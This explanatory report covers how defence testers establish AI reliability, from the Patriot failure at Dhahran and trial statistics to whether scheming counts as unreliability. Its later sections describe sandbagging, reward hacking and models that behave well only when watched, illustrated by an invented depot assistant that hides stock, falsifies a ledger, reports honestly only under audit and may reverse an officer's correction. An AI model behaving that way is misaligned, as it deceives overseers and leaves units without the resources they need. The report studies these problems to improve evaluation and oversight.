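# Reliability of AI systems in defence testing, and how scheming undermines it

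## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable?

In defence testing, an AI system is reliable if it dependably performs its intended functions, and dependably avoids undesirable acts, when people use it correctly. Armed forces want this of everything they field, whether the software identifies vehicles in drone footage or drafts staff papers, and they keep large test organisations to check for it. In the United States, those organisations belong to the Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025. Testers first look for faults during design and development, mostly in controlled conditions (developmental testing). They then have typical users operate the system under realistic conditions (operational testing). Officials use the evidence to decide whether to authorise the system's use.

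Test evidence is useful only if a system behaves in service roughly as it did under test. This is a safe assumption for most equipment, since a radar set does not work differently because someone is measuring it. Some AI researchers doubt that it is safe for the most capable AI models. They worry that a model might scheme, which means pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend and hiding the fact. Such a system could pass its tests and still misbehave in service. Whether it would count as unreliable depends on what "reliable" means, and engineers, defence officials and AI researchers have used the word in several senses.

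### Classical reliability and the battery at Dhahran

The oldest sense of reliability comes from engineering, where it means the probability that an item performs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, adopts an international standard's definition: the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", also for a given time and under given conditions. Because the time and conditions are part of the definition, a reliability figure for a truck engine on paved roads can't be assumed to hold for the same engine in desert sand.

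A system's reliability can depend on how long it has been running, as an air-defence failure in the Gulf War showed. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official inquiry by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. The system clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a target would appear next, the computer had to convert that count into a real number, and because its registers held only 24 bits, the conversion lost a little precision. The error in the calculated time grew from 0.0034 seconds after one hour of running to 0.0275 seconds after eight hours and 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours.

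A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so a clock error of a third of a second matters. After detecting a Scud, the radar looked for it again only inside a calculated patch of sky called the range gate. The clock error moved the gate off the target by 55 metres after eight hours of running, 137 after twenty and 687 after a hundred, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for longer than that. Army officials told the inquiry that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which would happen after about 20 hours.

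No part of the Patriot system at Dhahran had worn out or broken. Its designers had built it for use in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and expected crews to run it for only a few hours at one site before moving on. In Saudi Arabia, commanders put it in permanent positions and used it against missiles more than twice as fast. The system's tracking error grows with running time and target speed, so the longer runs and faster targets both made it worse. A reliability figure from runs of a few hours could have been excellent and correct, but it would not have shown how reliable the system was under the conditions at Dhahran.

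The Army had some warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli pattern of use was atypical but corrected the software anyway. They released the new version on 16 February, and it reached Dhahran on 26 February. They did not work out from the data when the system would stop tracking, though simple proportion gives the answer. On 21 February they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error.

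The crews were using the Patriot outside the conditions its designers had assumed, but their use was consistent with everything GAO reports they were told. Classical reliability takes the operating conditions as given, so it does not cover whether users know those conditions or can keep to them.

### Tate's three conditions

A later definition, written with AI in mind, does make room for the users. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

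1. Employed correctly, it will dependably do well what people intend it to do.
2. Employed correctly, it will dependably not do undesirable things.
3. Paired with its intended users, it will dependably receive correct employment from them.

David Tate is an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres for the US government. He wrote the paper to criticise loose talk of "building trust in" to AI systems, which he thinks conflates several kinds of trust held by different people. His definition allows for degrees ("to the extent that"), and "dependably" is a weaker requirement than "always".

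The condition on undesirable acts is more useful for an AI system than for a missile battery. The list of things a missile battery can do wrong is fairly short, so it would probably be enough to call each of them a failure and use the classical definition. That works less well for a system that learned its behaviour from examples and can write text, run programs or give orders to other software, because nobody can list in advance everything it ought not to do. Such a system may also complete the task perfectly but do something else besides, such as copying a file to a place where it does not belong, and a test that scores only the task would record a success.

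The condition on users covers designs that work in theory but fail when people use them. Tate's example is a self-driving car that leaves its driver idle for hours and then needs sudden, decisive action. People are very bad at that kind of monitoring, so the car cannot be trustworthy however good its software is. Tate also cites work from 2015 on software that helped physicians read medical images. The software improved their detection of cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and in some cases patients did worse. Tate reports that this has been explained as a "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. The Patriot at Dhahran would also fail this condition, because its designers relied on a pattern of use that its crews were not clearly told to follow.

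The Department of Defense has since adopted the three conditions in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams. The guidebook lists them nearly word for word but gives them less prominence than Tate did. They appear in a subsection on why testers need to see how machine-learning models work, under the rule that any AI model must be "sufficiently trustworthy for its intended use".

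The guidebook has "the model" where Tate wrote "system", and "designed to do" where Tate wrote "intended to do". The first change narrows the definition, because a model is only one component of a fielded system, which also includes sensors, an interface, access limits and an operator, any of which might catch a bad output or make it worse. The second change matters because developers don't design a machine-learning model's behaviour the way the Patriot's programmers designed its clock routine. They set up a process by which the model learns a procedure from many examples. "Designed to do" can then only mean the developers' purpose, and the procedure the model learned may differ from it.

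### From trustworthiness to reliability

Tate and the guidebook call all this trustworthiness. The link to "reliability" comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for scheming. Its October 2025 memorandum, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025), takes the word "reliable" from DoD's ethical principles for AI, joins it to the guidebook's "sufficiently trustworthy", and explains the two together by the conditions on intended functions and undesirable acts. It leaves out the condition on users, so reliability in this sense concerns how a model behaves when it is employed correctly. Whether it will be employed correctly is a separate question.

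Apollo has an interest here, since the memorandum goes on to recommend that the government run scheming evaluations. The guidebook gives the reading mixed support. In one passage, the Department of Defense tells testers that stakeholders need assurance that a model makes its decisions "for the right reasons" to be confident that it is reliable and has not merely been "getting lucky", which requires much more than counting failures per hour. Elsewhere, the guidebook matches the known problems of machine learning to DoD's ethical principles and lists two under reliability: brittleness, and a lack of robustness, which leads to very poor performance on unfamiliar inputs. Both are shortfalls in performance, and neither involves a model doing something it was supposed to leave alone. Pistillo and Stix therefore use the word more broadly than the department does, though the department had already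 begun to broaden it in the same way.

The Department of Defense's own principle is older, dating from February 2020. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* defines "reliable" to mean that AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and that their safety, security and effectiveness will undergo testing and assurance within those uses across their whole life cycles. Read literally, a capability meets the principle if someone has defined its uses and keeps testing it within them. The principle does not specify how well the capability must perform.

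The glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, partly fills the gap. It repeats the 2020 principle and adds that reliable capabilities generate "consistent and accurate outputs", withstand errors and recover quickly from interruptions. Testers can measure these system properties, but the definition still does not mention undesirable acts. DoD places avoiding "unintended consequences" under another of its five principles, "governable", so it already partly covers, under a different name, the behaviour that Pistillo and Stix include in reliability. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test procedures for them mature, and the guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to future editions. The fullest official definition therefore does not cover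 the models that prompt most of the worry about scheming.

Britain's version is closer to Tate's. The Ministry of Defence's reliability principle, as *The UK's AI Principles* reproduces it, requires AI-enabled systems to fulfil "their intended design and deployment criteria" and to perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters". The ministry must review and test those parameters regularly, particularly as systems learn or move into new contexts. A system can fail this standard, and the review requirement covers situations like the Patriot's, in which old equipment is used in a new setting. The ministry prefers the word "dependable" for the general aim. Its directive of November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, is what it describes as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

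NIST keeps the engineering definition but widens its scope. It treats reliability as a goal for the "overall correctness" of an AI system's operation under the conditions of expected use, over a period that may be the system's entire lifetime. NIST distinguishes reliability from validation, which is objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use, and from robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance across many circumstances, including unanticipated uses. The line between reliability and robustness therefore depends on which uses are expected, and this is hard to determine for a general-purpose model.

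### Assurance, governability, misalignment and scheming

Reliability is a property of the system, whereas assurance is decision-makers' justified confidence, based on evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for them to authorise a stated use. According to Tate, the level of assurance depends on whose trust is at issue, how much confidence is needed given the risks and benefits, and how much the available evidence justifies. An assurance case (called an "assurance package" in the guidebook) is the set of explicit arguments that connects the evidence to the conclusion. Much of that evidence comes from testing.

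Tate uses the return of the Boeing 737 Max to illustrate how audiences differ. American Airlines publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. That may have reassured passengers, but it was irrelevant to regulators. He also compares early machine learning to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. A system can be perfectly reliable and still lack assurance if nobody has the evidence to show that it is reliable.

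Governability is the ability of those responsible for a system to detect unintended behaviour and to disengage or deactivate the system. The Department of Defense's texts are unclear about who has this ability. The glossary of its operational testing manual ascribes it to the AI capabilities themselves, whereas Pistillo and Stix assign it to the agencies that deploy them. The difference has little practical importance for ordinary software, but a system that might resist shutdown should not control its own deactivation. Operators may also be able to shut a system down but poorly equipped to detect a fault, as at Dhahran. The crew there could have restarted the Patriot in about a minute, but it had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders had decided against external ones for fear that they would cause a shutdown. The crew therefore had little means of seeing that a restart was necessary.

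A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. This can happen by accident, for instance when developers specify a goal imperfectly or when service conditions differ too much from training. It can also be deliberate, if an insider or a hostile state poisons the model. The guidebook illustrates the accidental kind with an office that rewards its clerks for the number of forms they process, and so may get sloppy work and returned forms. A model whose training reward does not match mission success can go wrong in the same way. Scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking.

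Scheming is the pursuit of misaligned goals while hiding one's true goals or capabilities. This concealment distinguishes it from other faults. Anyone who recorded eight hours of data could find the Patriot's clock error, as the Israelis did, but a scheming model might behave better specifically when someone is recording. Pistillo and Stix treat scheming as a red flag for both reliability and governability.

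They add that a model can follow its developer's published rules faithfully and still work against the agency that deploys it, which complicates the question of whose intentions count. Suppose a developer has trained its model to safeguard privacy, and an intelligence service wants to use it to collect intelligence. If the model openly declines, the developer may say it is working as designed, while the service may say it doesn't do the job it was bought for. If the model pretends to comply but secretly does less than it could, it is scheming against the service, even if the developer only wanted to protect privacy.

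### Correct employment when the uses are open-ended

Every version of Tate's conditions on behaviour starts from correct employment. This means using a system for the purpose, in the conditions and with the kind of operator for which it was designed and approved. For a conventional weapon, military planners write much of this down in a concept of employment, which the Department of Defense (DoD) describes as an account of how to apply specific technologies or forces to a particular mission, task or procedure, detailed enough to inform a programme's requirements. Some AI systems fit this pattern well. DoD's Maven, for example, has the describable job of detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video, and a tester can ask how often it does that job properly.

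A large language model, which can write text or code in response to almost any request, has no specified job until a user gives it one. DoD now distributes these models widely. Under the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) adopted in January, the GenAI.mil programme is to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading commercial models, at all classification levels. The Secretary of War also gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services, and told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

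Lawful employment of such a model is not necessarily correct employment. A contract clause on lawful use settles what the supplier may forbid, but not what the model does well or under which conditions anyone has tested it. Running a Patriot for 100 hours was lawful, for example, but that did not make it correct employment. If every lawful request from three million people counts as correct employment, the qualification "when employed correctly" excludes almost nothing. Reliability would then include much of what NIST calls robustness, which is performance in uses that nobody anticipated, and a tester would have to answer for a range of tasks with no clear limit.

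It is more workable to judge an AI system's reliability separately for each use. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, DoD's approach to responsible AI still implements the 2020 principles, which require explicit, well-defined uses, even though the January strategy added a demand for models free of usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. DoD already counts its AI by "use case", meaning a specific scenario in which it employs AI, and had reported 378 of them by February 2026. On this reading, any claim that a general-purpose model is reliable has to specify the use. The same model may be reliable for summarising maintenance logs, unreliable for choosing targets, and unexamined for most of what its users will ask of it.

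Assessing a model separately for each use has a drawback, because its behaviour in one use may bear on all the others. An officer who relies on a model for planning would want to know if it conceals a goal while sorting invoices, even though the two uses have separate files. The model being assessed also keeps changing. Under the January strategy, the Department of War wants the latest models in service within 30 days of their public release. According to the guidebook, every retraining on new data changes a model's performance, sometimes significantly and in ways that are generally unpredictable. A finding of reliability therefore has to name the version of the model as well as the use.

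## How do defence testers establish reliability?

Testers gather evidence of a military system's reliability in stages, from early prototypes to years after delivery, because no single test is enough to show it. Officials use this evidence to decide whether to keep paying for development, start full production or change how forces use the system. Testers can run only a limited number of trials, so they need statistics to judge how far the results apply to later use. Both the staged testing and the statistics work better for conventional hardware than for machine learning.

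### From early prototypes to re-testing in service

Contractors and government testers share the first stage, developmental testing. The programme manager, who is responsible for delivering the system, uses the results to find faults while they are still cheap to fix and to check that the contractor has met the contract. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89* (2020), testers start work while officials are still drafting the requirements, to make sure each one can be measured. Later they look for the causes of failures, compare the growth in classical reliability with the programme's plan, and stress the system in mission-like conditions. Their results help officials decide whether the programme can enter its next phase and whether it is ready for operational testing, and can also affect the contractor's incentive payments. In its guidebook, the Department also assigns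 developmental testers to detect and diagnose reward hacking in models that learn by trial and reward.

The government alone is responsible for operational testing, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Each military department has an operational test agency that reports directly to the head of its service. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the agency must use trained operators, realistic threats and equipment that matches what forces will receive. The contractor's staff may take part only in the roles they would have on real missions. For example, a company engineer may not restart the software during the test unless one would be there to do so in the field. For major programmes, the main test, called initial operational test and evaluation, informs the decision to begin full-rate production. Agencies can assess prototypes earlier, but those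 assessments cannot replace the main test.

The agency's two central findings concern effectiveness and suitability. Operational effectiveness is how well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. The definition refers to the unit because accurate equipment can still be useless to its users. Software that identifies every vehicle in a video but takes ten minutes to do so may not help a crew that has to decide in one. Operational suitability is how well forces can field the system and keep it in use. A radar that finds every target when it works but breaks down twice a day could be effective and still be unsuitable.

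Classical reliability is one of fifteen considerations that the Department of Defense lists under suitability; others include transportability, safety and training. No single finding matches the broader sense of reliability that comes from Tate's conditions. Effectiveness mostly covers whether a system does its job well, and safety partly covers whether it does undesirable things. For AI-enabled systems, the Department comes closer to Tate in its manual on operational testing. There it tells agencies to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and to measure how often a system performs unintended tasks, although testers can count only the ones that somebody notices.

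Testing continues after the system enters service. The Department of Defense calls for follow-on operational testing when engineers modify a system, when its performance degrades, or when it faces a new mission, environment or threat. The programme manager and the test agency have to agree on measurable triggers, which can include the passage of time. Under these rules, the Patriot's move to Saudi Arabia would have called for a new test.

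The department expects follow-on testing to be "more dynamic" for AI-enabled systems because they change more often. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major defence programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability. By contrast, the January strategy sets a 30-day pace for new AI models. At that pace, most of the testing that matters for a given version would have to be re-testing.

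### What the test master plan fixes in advance

Before testing begins, a team of the programme's testers, users and other interested offices writes a Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP). The plan must set out the objectives and measures for each kind of test, the conditions for starting and finishing each phase, the data that testers will collect, and the money and facilities they will need. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) also requires a table that lists, for each coming decision, the criteria the system must meet first and the data that will show whether it has met them. For example, the entry for a decision on full production might require a 95% chance of completing a 24-hour mission without failure, and specify how many hours ordinary crews must run the system to provide the evidence.

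The plan's main value is that people agree on what would count as success before they see the results. By the operational test, a programme may have years of work and a great deal of money behind it, and people can start to think that a threshold it missed was too strict. Operational testing cannot begin until the responsible official has approved the plan and its projected funding. During a test, the Department of Defense requires the test lead to consult the agency's commander before departing from the approved test plan, and to record and sign any revision. If required data go missing, the test is incomplete unless the Pentagon's director of operational testing waives the requirement.

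A threshold fixed early can still be the wrong one. The Department of Defense gives the example of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detecting an attack, training will penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may learn to raise so many false alarms that no unit can use it, even though it meets the contract's measure. A master plan also covers only the behaviour that planners thought to measure, so the Department of Defense separately requires testers of AI-enabled systems to document unexpected outcomes.

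The director of operational testing approves master plans for programmes on an oversight list. For other programmes, the official who decides whether the programme may proceed approves them. The director's list shrank from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The Secretary of Defense had ordered the cuts, telling the office to drop redundant work and functions that the law did not require.

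GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that systems would reach forces with "undocumented operational shortfalls". Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reported that, as of February 2026, the director's oversight list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on the faster "middle tier" route, which is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding.

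### How many clean trials are enough?

For equipment that runs continuously, the usual starting point is the mean time between failures (MTBF). The simplest model assumes a constant failure rate, so that the risk of failure in the next hour is the same however long the item has been running. In each short interval dt, the probability R that the item is still working falls by the fraction dt/MTBF. This gives the equation dR/dt = −R/MTBF, and its solution is

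R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF).

An item with an MTBF of 500 hours therefore has a probability of exp(−24/500), or about 95%, of completing a 24-hour mission without failure. Its probability of running for the full 500 hours is only exp(−1), or about 37%, so the MTBF is not a guaranteed lifetime. A 99% probability of completing the 24-hour mission would require an MTBF of almost 2,400 hours.

Testers have to infer an item's true mean time between failures (MTBF) from test results. If the MTBF were 500 hours, the chance of the item running for T hours without failing would be exp(−T/500), which drops to 5% when T is about 1,500 hours. So if the item runs for 1,500 hours without failing, testers can state with 95% confidence that its MTBF is at least 500 hours. Assuming a constant failure rate, thirty items running for 50 hours each without failing would provide the same evidence.

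The Patriot shows how badly this can go wrong. If testers had run it 188 times for eight hours each, restarting it after every run, they would have accumulated just over 1,500 hours without a failure from the clock error. The formula would then have given at least an 82% chance of running for 100 hours without failure. In reality, a battery lost the ability to track a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous running. The short tests would have missed this because the risk of failure depended on how long the system had been running since its last restart.

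Some equipment works in single attempts, such as a missile launch or the classification of an image. If each attempt succeeds with probability R, the chance that n independent attempts all succeed is R multiplied by itself n times. To show a success rate R with confidence C, testers need enough attempts that a system no better than R would have a clean record at most 1 − C of the time. For a test that allows no failures, this gives

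n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R),

rounded up to a whole number. Showing 99% success with 95% confidence takes ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, so 299 clean trials. The number rises steeply with the success rate:

| Success rate to show | Clean trials for 80% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

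A test plan that allows one failure needs 473 trials to show a 99% success rate with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test procedure, which passes a system at most 5% of the time if its true success rate is 99% or lower. A particular system that passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough.

These figures depend on the trials resembling real use. A recognition system might always work by day but fail on a fifth of its attempts at night. If 5% of the trials take place at night, the expected success rate in trials is 99%. If half of its missions take place at night, the expected rate in service is 90%. The trial figure would be correct for the mix of conditions tested, but the system would fail ten times as often as its users expected.

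The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers fly 23 sorties on each of 13 days, for a total of 299, and the system's success depends entirely on the day's weather. All the sorties on a given day will then succeed or fail together, so the test amounts to 13 trials. Thirteen clean trials show only that the success rate is at least about 79%, with 95% confidence. A test set of hundreds of images has the same problem if most of them are frames from a few videos.

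Finally, the formulas assume that being tested does not change how the system behaves. If a system could recognise trials and behave differently in them, 299 trials without a failure would measure only its reliability in trials. Running 3,000 would measure that more precisely but would still not show how reliable the system is in service.

### Why machine learning strains the methods

The Department of Defense considers mean time between failures (MTBF) too simple for systems that use machine learning. Software does not wear out, and the usual statistical models of failure rates do not describe how its defects are discovered. The size and timing of a learned model's errors are both hard to predict. MTBF gives a slightly misplaced map marker the same weight as a friendly vehicle labelled hostile. The department therefore expects testers to define new measures, keep the system's whole performance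 history and give decision-makers more information than they are used to getting.

Brittleness, where a very small change in the input can sharply change the output, makes failures hard to reproduce. A tester can drive the same vehicle past the same camera at the same time of day, but slight differences in light, dust and angle will give the model a different set of pixels. The model may therefore still have the fault even if the failure does not recur on the second pass.

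Brittleness also makes it hard to define the limits of safe use. Engineers describe most physical systems by a performance envelope, such as the altitudes, speeds and weather in which an aircraft can fly. Inside the envelope, behaviour usually changes smoothly, and theory or experience shows where the exceptions are. Aircraft behave differently near the speed of sound, and two-way voice communication becomes much harder as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. A learned model's unacceptable results may instead be scattered throughout its range of use, and the Department of Defense notes that in most cases no theory predicts where they will be. Telling operators to stay within certain limits does not help much if some failures lie well inside them.

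Testers cannot try every combination of range, light, speed and weather, so standard test designs use a spread of points and a statistical model to estimate performance between them. If a sensor works well at one kilometre and at two, it will normally work at one and a half. According to the Department of Defense, these methods assume that performance varies continuously with the conditions and that results at the tested points limit how large the errors between them can be. These assumptions can fail for machine learning, and the designs then tend to overestimate how predictable the system is and miss its worst behaviour.

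The formula for clean trials avoids this weakness because it requires no assumption about what happens between one condition and the next. It works even for a brittle model, as long as testers draw their trials at random from the conditions of real use. Such sampling is difficult for a future war, and the result is still only an average over those conditions. If a model fails on one input in a thousand, testers who run 299 random trials have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. Commanders might accept that failure rate if the failures came at random, but an enemy who worked out what triggers them could cause one at will.

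The Department of Defense wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, often with different methods. Conventional test designs may be enough for the average. To find the worst cases, testers can use red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, or automated searches that use each result to choose the next input. Testers need an approved simulation for some of these searches because they can't run them on a live range. For some models, testers can prove mathematically that the error will never exceed a certain size.

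The formulas above do not apply to results from a search for failures. A red team that finds six failures in a thousand attempts has not measured a failure rate of 0.6%, because it did not sample ordinary use. If it finds none, that result cannot be converted into a confidence level, since another team might have looked elsewhere. Officials therefore have to weigh an estimated failure rate against a list of known failures, and may have to choose which to prioritise in the design. Developers can sometimes train a model to avoid extreme errors if they accept more error on average. Which is better depends on the mission.

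The official guidance has been stable so far. In June 2026, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no edition of the guidebook later than February 2025. In July, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still gave the December 2024 date for the manual on operational testing of AI, with no changes. Revisions may be coming, because the department ordered less test oversight and simpler test requirements in November 2025, and GAO reports that as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its policies on weapon testing.

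### Test data that developers do not see

A learned model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. The Department of Defense's manual therefore divides the data into four sets. Developers use a training set to teach the model and a validation set to adjust the learning process. They share a third set, the test set, with testers so that both groups evaluate the finished model in the same way. The fourth, the independent test set, has no examples in common with the other three, and developers do not see it.

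The programme manager appoints a "trusted agent" to help the test agencies develop the independent set and keep it separate. The set should represent real operations and draw on existing scenarios, such as those that defence planners use. It should include some examples similar to the training data, others that differ, and some false or erroneous inputs. It may mix real and synthetic data. The test agencies also need access to the training data, partly to tell how far the two sets differ. The independent set is supposed to grow over time to cover more of the conditions in which forces will use the system.

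Withholding the test data protects against memorisation. A model that has learned the particular photographs in its training set, instead of the general appearance of a tank, will score lower on photographs it has never seen. Withholding the data also protects against developers tuning a model to the test, which they can do without intending to cheat. A team that tries fifty versions and keeps the one that scores best on a shared test set has partly fitted its model to that set, even if the model never trained on it.

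An independent test set offers less protection each time the agency uses it and reports the result. A system that succeeds 98.5% of the time falls short of a 99% requirement and has about a 1% chance of passing 299 trials without failure. If its developers submit twenty retrained versions that are no better, and the versions' errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is about 20%. Detailed feedback on the failures would make the problem worse, since developers could correct those cases without improving the model in general. Adding new examples helps, provided the agency also counts the attempts.

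Keeping the test data secret does not make it representative. If the planners' scenarios leave out a type of camouflage that the enemy later adopts, the independent set will probably leave it out too, and the model's score will not show how well it handles that camouflage. Labelling errors can also go undetected if the same specialists labelled the training and test data and made the same mistakes in both. A brittle model can get every withheld image right and still fail on a slightly different one.

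Withholding the examples also does not hide that a system is being tested. This hardly matters for an image classifier, because it cannot use the information. A more capable system might tell a test from real use by its form or setting, even if every question were new.

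## Does scheming count as a failure of reliability?

Defence testers have a practical reason to care whether scheming counts as unreliability. If it does, the existing rules on reliability already oblige them to look for it. If it is a separate problem, someone has to give them the task, along with the staff and money to carry it out. Pistillo and Stix argue that it does count. Their argument has four steps:

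1. A reliable model, correctly employed, dependably does its job and avoids undesirable acts.
2. A scheming model has a misaligned goal and hides its goals or abilities.
3. Such a model will not dependably do its job, and may do undesirable things, even when people employ it correctly.
4. Scheming is therefore a "red flag" for unreliability.

The first two steps are mostly definitions, so the argument depends on the third, which Pistillo and Stix support with examples. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities (sandbagging), sabotage the test, or leak sensitive data to the press or to company staff without security clearance. They also expect that misaligned models will often hide their goals, because avoiding detection helps a model achieve almost any goal its overseers would object to.

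A hidden goal need not interfere with the work every day, though. A model might do excellent work for a year because that happens to serve its goal, and its record would look just like a reliable model's. The model would still not be reliable, because "dependably" also covers conditions of correct use that have not come up yet. It behaves well only while its goal and its users' goal agree, and nobody has checked when they stop agreeing. This fits the Department of Defense's advice that a model should make its decisions "for the right reasons".

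In their memorandum, Pistillo and Stix write that scheming "can be" a red flag. Their online summary makes the stronger claim that models which act on their scheming capabilities "are not reliable". This follows from the definition of reliability, provided that people were using the model correctly when it acted. The memorandum's more cautious wording suits a tester who has seen one suspicious episode in a laboratory and does not know what caused it.

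### Testing as a background check

Pistillo and Stix know of no evaluation that can guarantee that a model tends to behave as intended. Evaluations can only catch cases in which it does not. Pistillo and Stix therefore compare testing to a background check, which looks for anything that casts doubt on a model's reliability. Undisclosed foreign contacts may be enough to deny an officer a security clearance, but finding none does not prove that the officer is loyal.

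A clean result is still some evidence that a model isn't scheming, and its strength depends on how often the evaluation would catch a schemer. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and their evaluation exposes half of all schemers and never flags an honest model. After a clean result, the chance that the model is scheming falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. If the evaluation exposed only one schemer in twenty, the chance would fall only to about 9.5%.

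Testers rarely know what proportion of scheming models their evaluation would expose, because measuring that would require a set of models already known to be scheming. With an ordinary fault that appears at random in 1% of uses, by contrast, testers can calculate how likely they are to see it in 299 trials.

### Two assistants with the same wrong number

The argument is partly right, as an invented case shows. An army depot uses an AI assistant to track spare parts, report stock to units and recommend orders. In training, its developers rewarded it for rarely running out of anything, and it learned to keep the shelves full rather than keep vehicles working. The depot has 60 fuel pumps. The assistant reports 40, keeps 20 in reserve and alters the ledger to match. A unit that needs 50 pumps postpones its repairs. At a second depot, the assistant also reports 40 pumps out of 60, but because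 it misreads the labels on a pallet of 20.

Both assistants have failed by Tate's conditions, because they gave a false figure and vehicles stayed off the road. The conditions concern behaviour, so testers can record both failures without settling whether software can want anything, which is an advantage of treating scheming as unreliability.

The two assistants differ when someone tries to find and fix the fault. Suppose each gets 4% of its stock reports wrong in ordinary service. The misreading assistant makes the same mistakes whether or not anyone is checking, so its chance of getting through 299 audited reports without an error is about five in a million. The hoarding assistant will pass all 299 if it reports honestly whenever it expects an audit. Clearer labels would fix the misreading assistant's errors, but they wouldn't stop the hoarding assistant from filing false reports. If an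 officer corrects the ledger, the hoarding assistant may also change it back.

Misalignment would be much less of a problem without concealment. If the hoarding assistant reported "40 available, 20 held in reserve", it would still be pursuing a goal nobody gave it, but an officer could see the reserve and release it.

Some analysts use "reliability" more narrowly. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno describes a spectrum of misaligned behaviour. Ordinary errors, such as accidental false statements, are at one end. Strategic misalignment, where a model conceals information or breaks one instruction to satisfy another, is in the middle. Lasting goals that are incompatible with human control are at the far end. Musheno calls the ordinary errors failures of reliability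 and contrasts them with deliberate attempts to overcome oversight. By this definition, only the misreading assistant is unreliable. This is close to everyday usage, but a tester who adopted it could have to certify the hoarding assistant as reliable even though it was keeping units waiting for their pumps.

### Capacity and propensity

The capacity to scheme should not by itself count as a failure of reliability, although Pistillo and Stix sometimes write as if it were the red flag. An assistant that can keep a ledger can probably falsify one, just as a competent quartermaster could steal. According to *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, the most advanced language models have a general capacity to understand and conceal misalignment because they learned from so much human writing about goals, strategy and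 deception. If this capacity made a model unreliable, nearly every advanced model would fail, and the label would not help anyone choose between them.

Pistillo and Stix concede most of this in a footnote, where they call scheming capabilities a first but incomplete warning sign. They recommend testing both capacity and propensity (what a model tends to do), and recording how often it acts.

Capacity and propensity need different measurements, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, explain. More ability normally helps on a test. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success as

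P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply the chance changes as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

A model can fail because a propensity is too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply two such curves, one that rises at a lower limit and one that falls at an upper limit, and rescale the result so that it peaks at 1. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, even if both can do the arithmetic.

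The researchers wrote questions easy enough that ability would not limit the results. They used prompts to push six families of models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. The tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with ability scores predicted it better than using either alone. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), adds more tendencies on the same scale, from −3 to +3.

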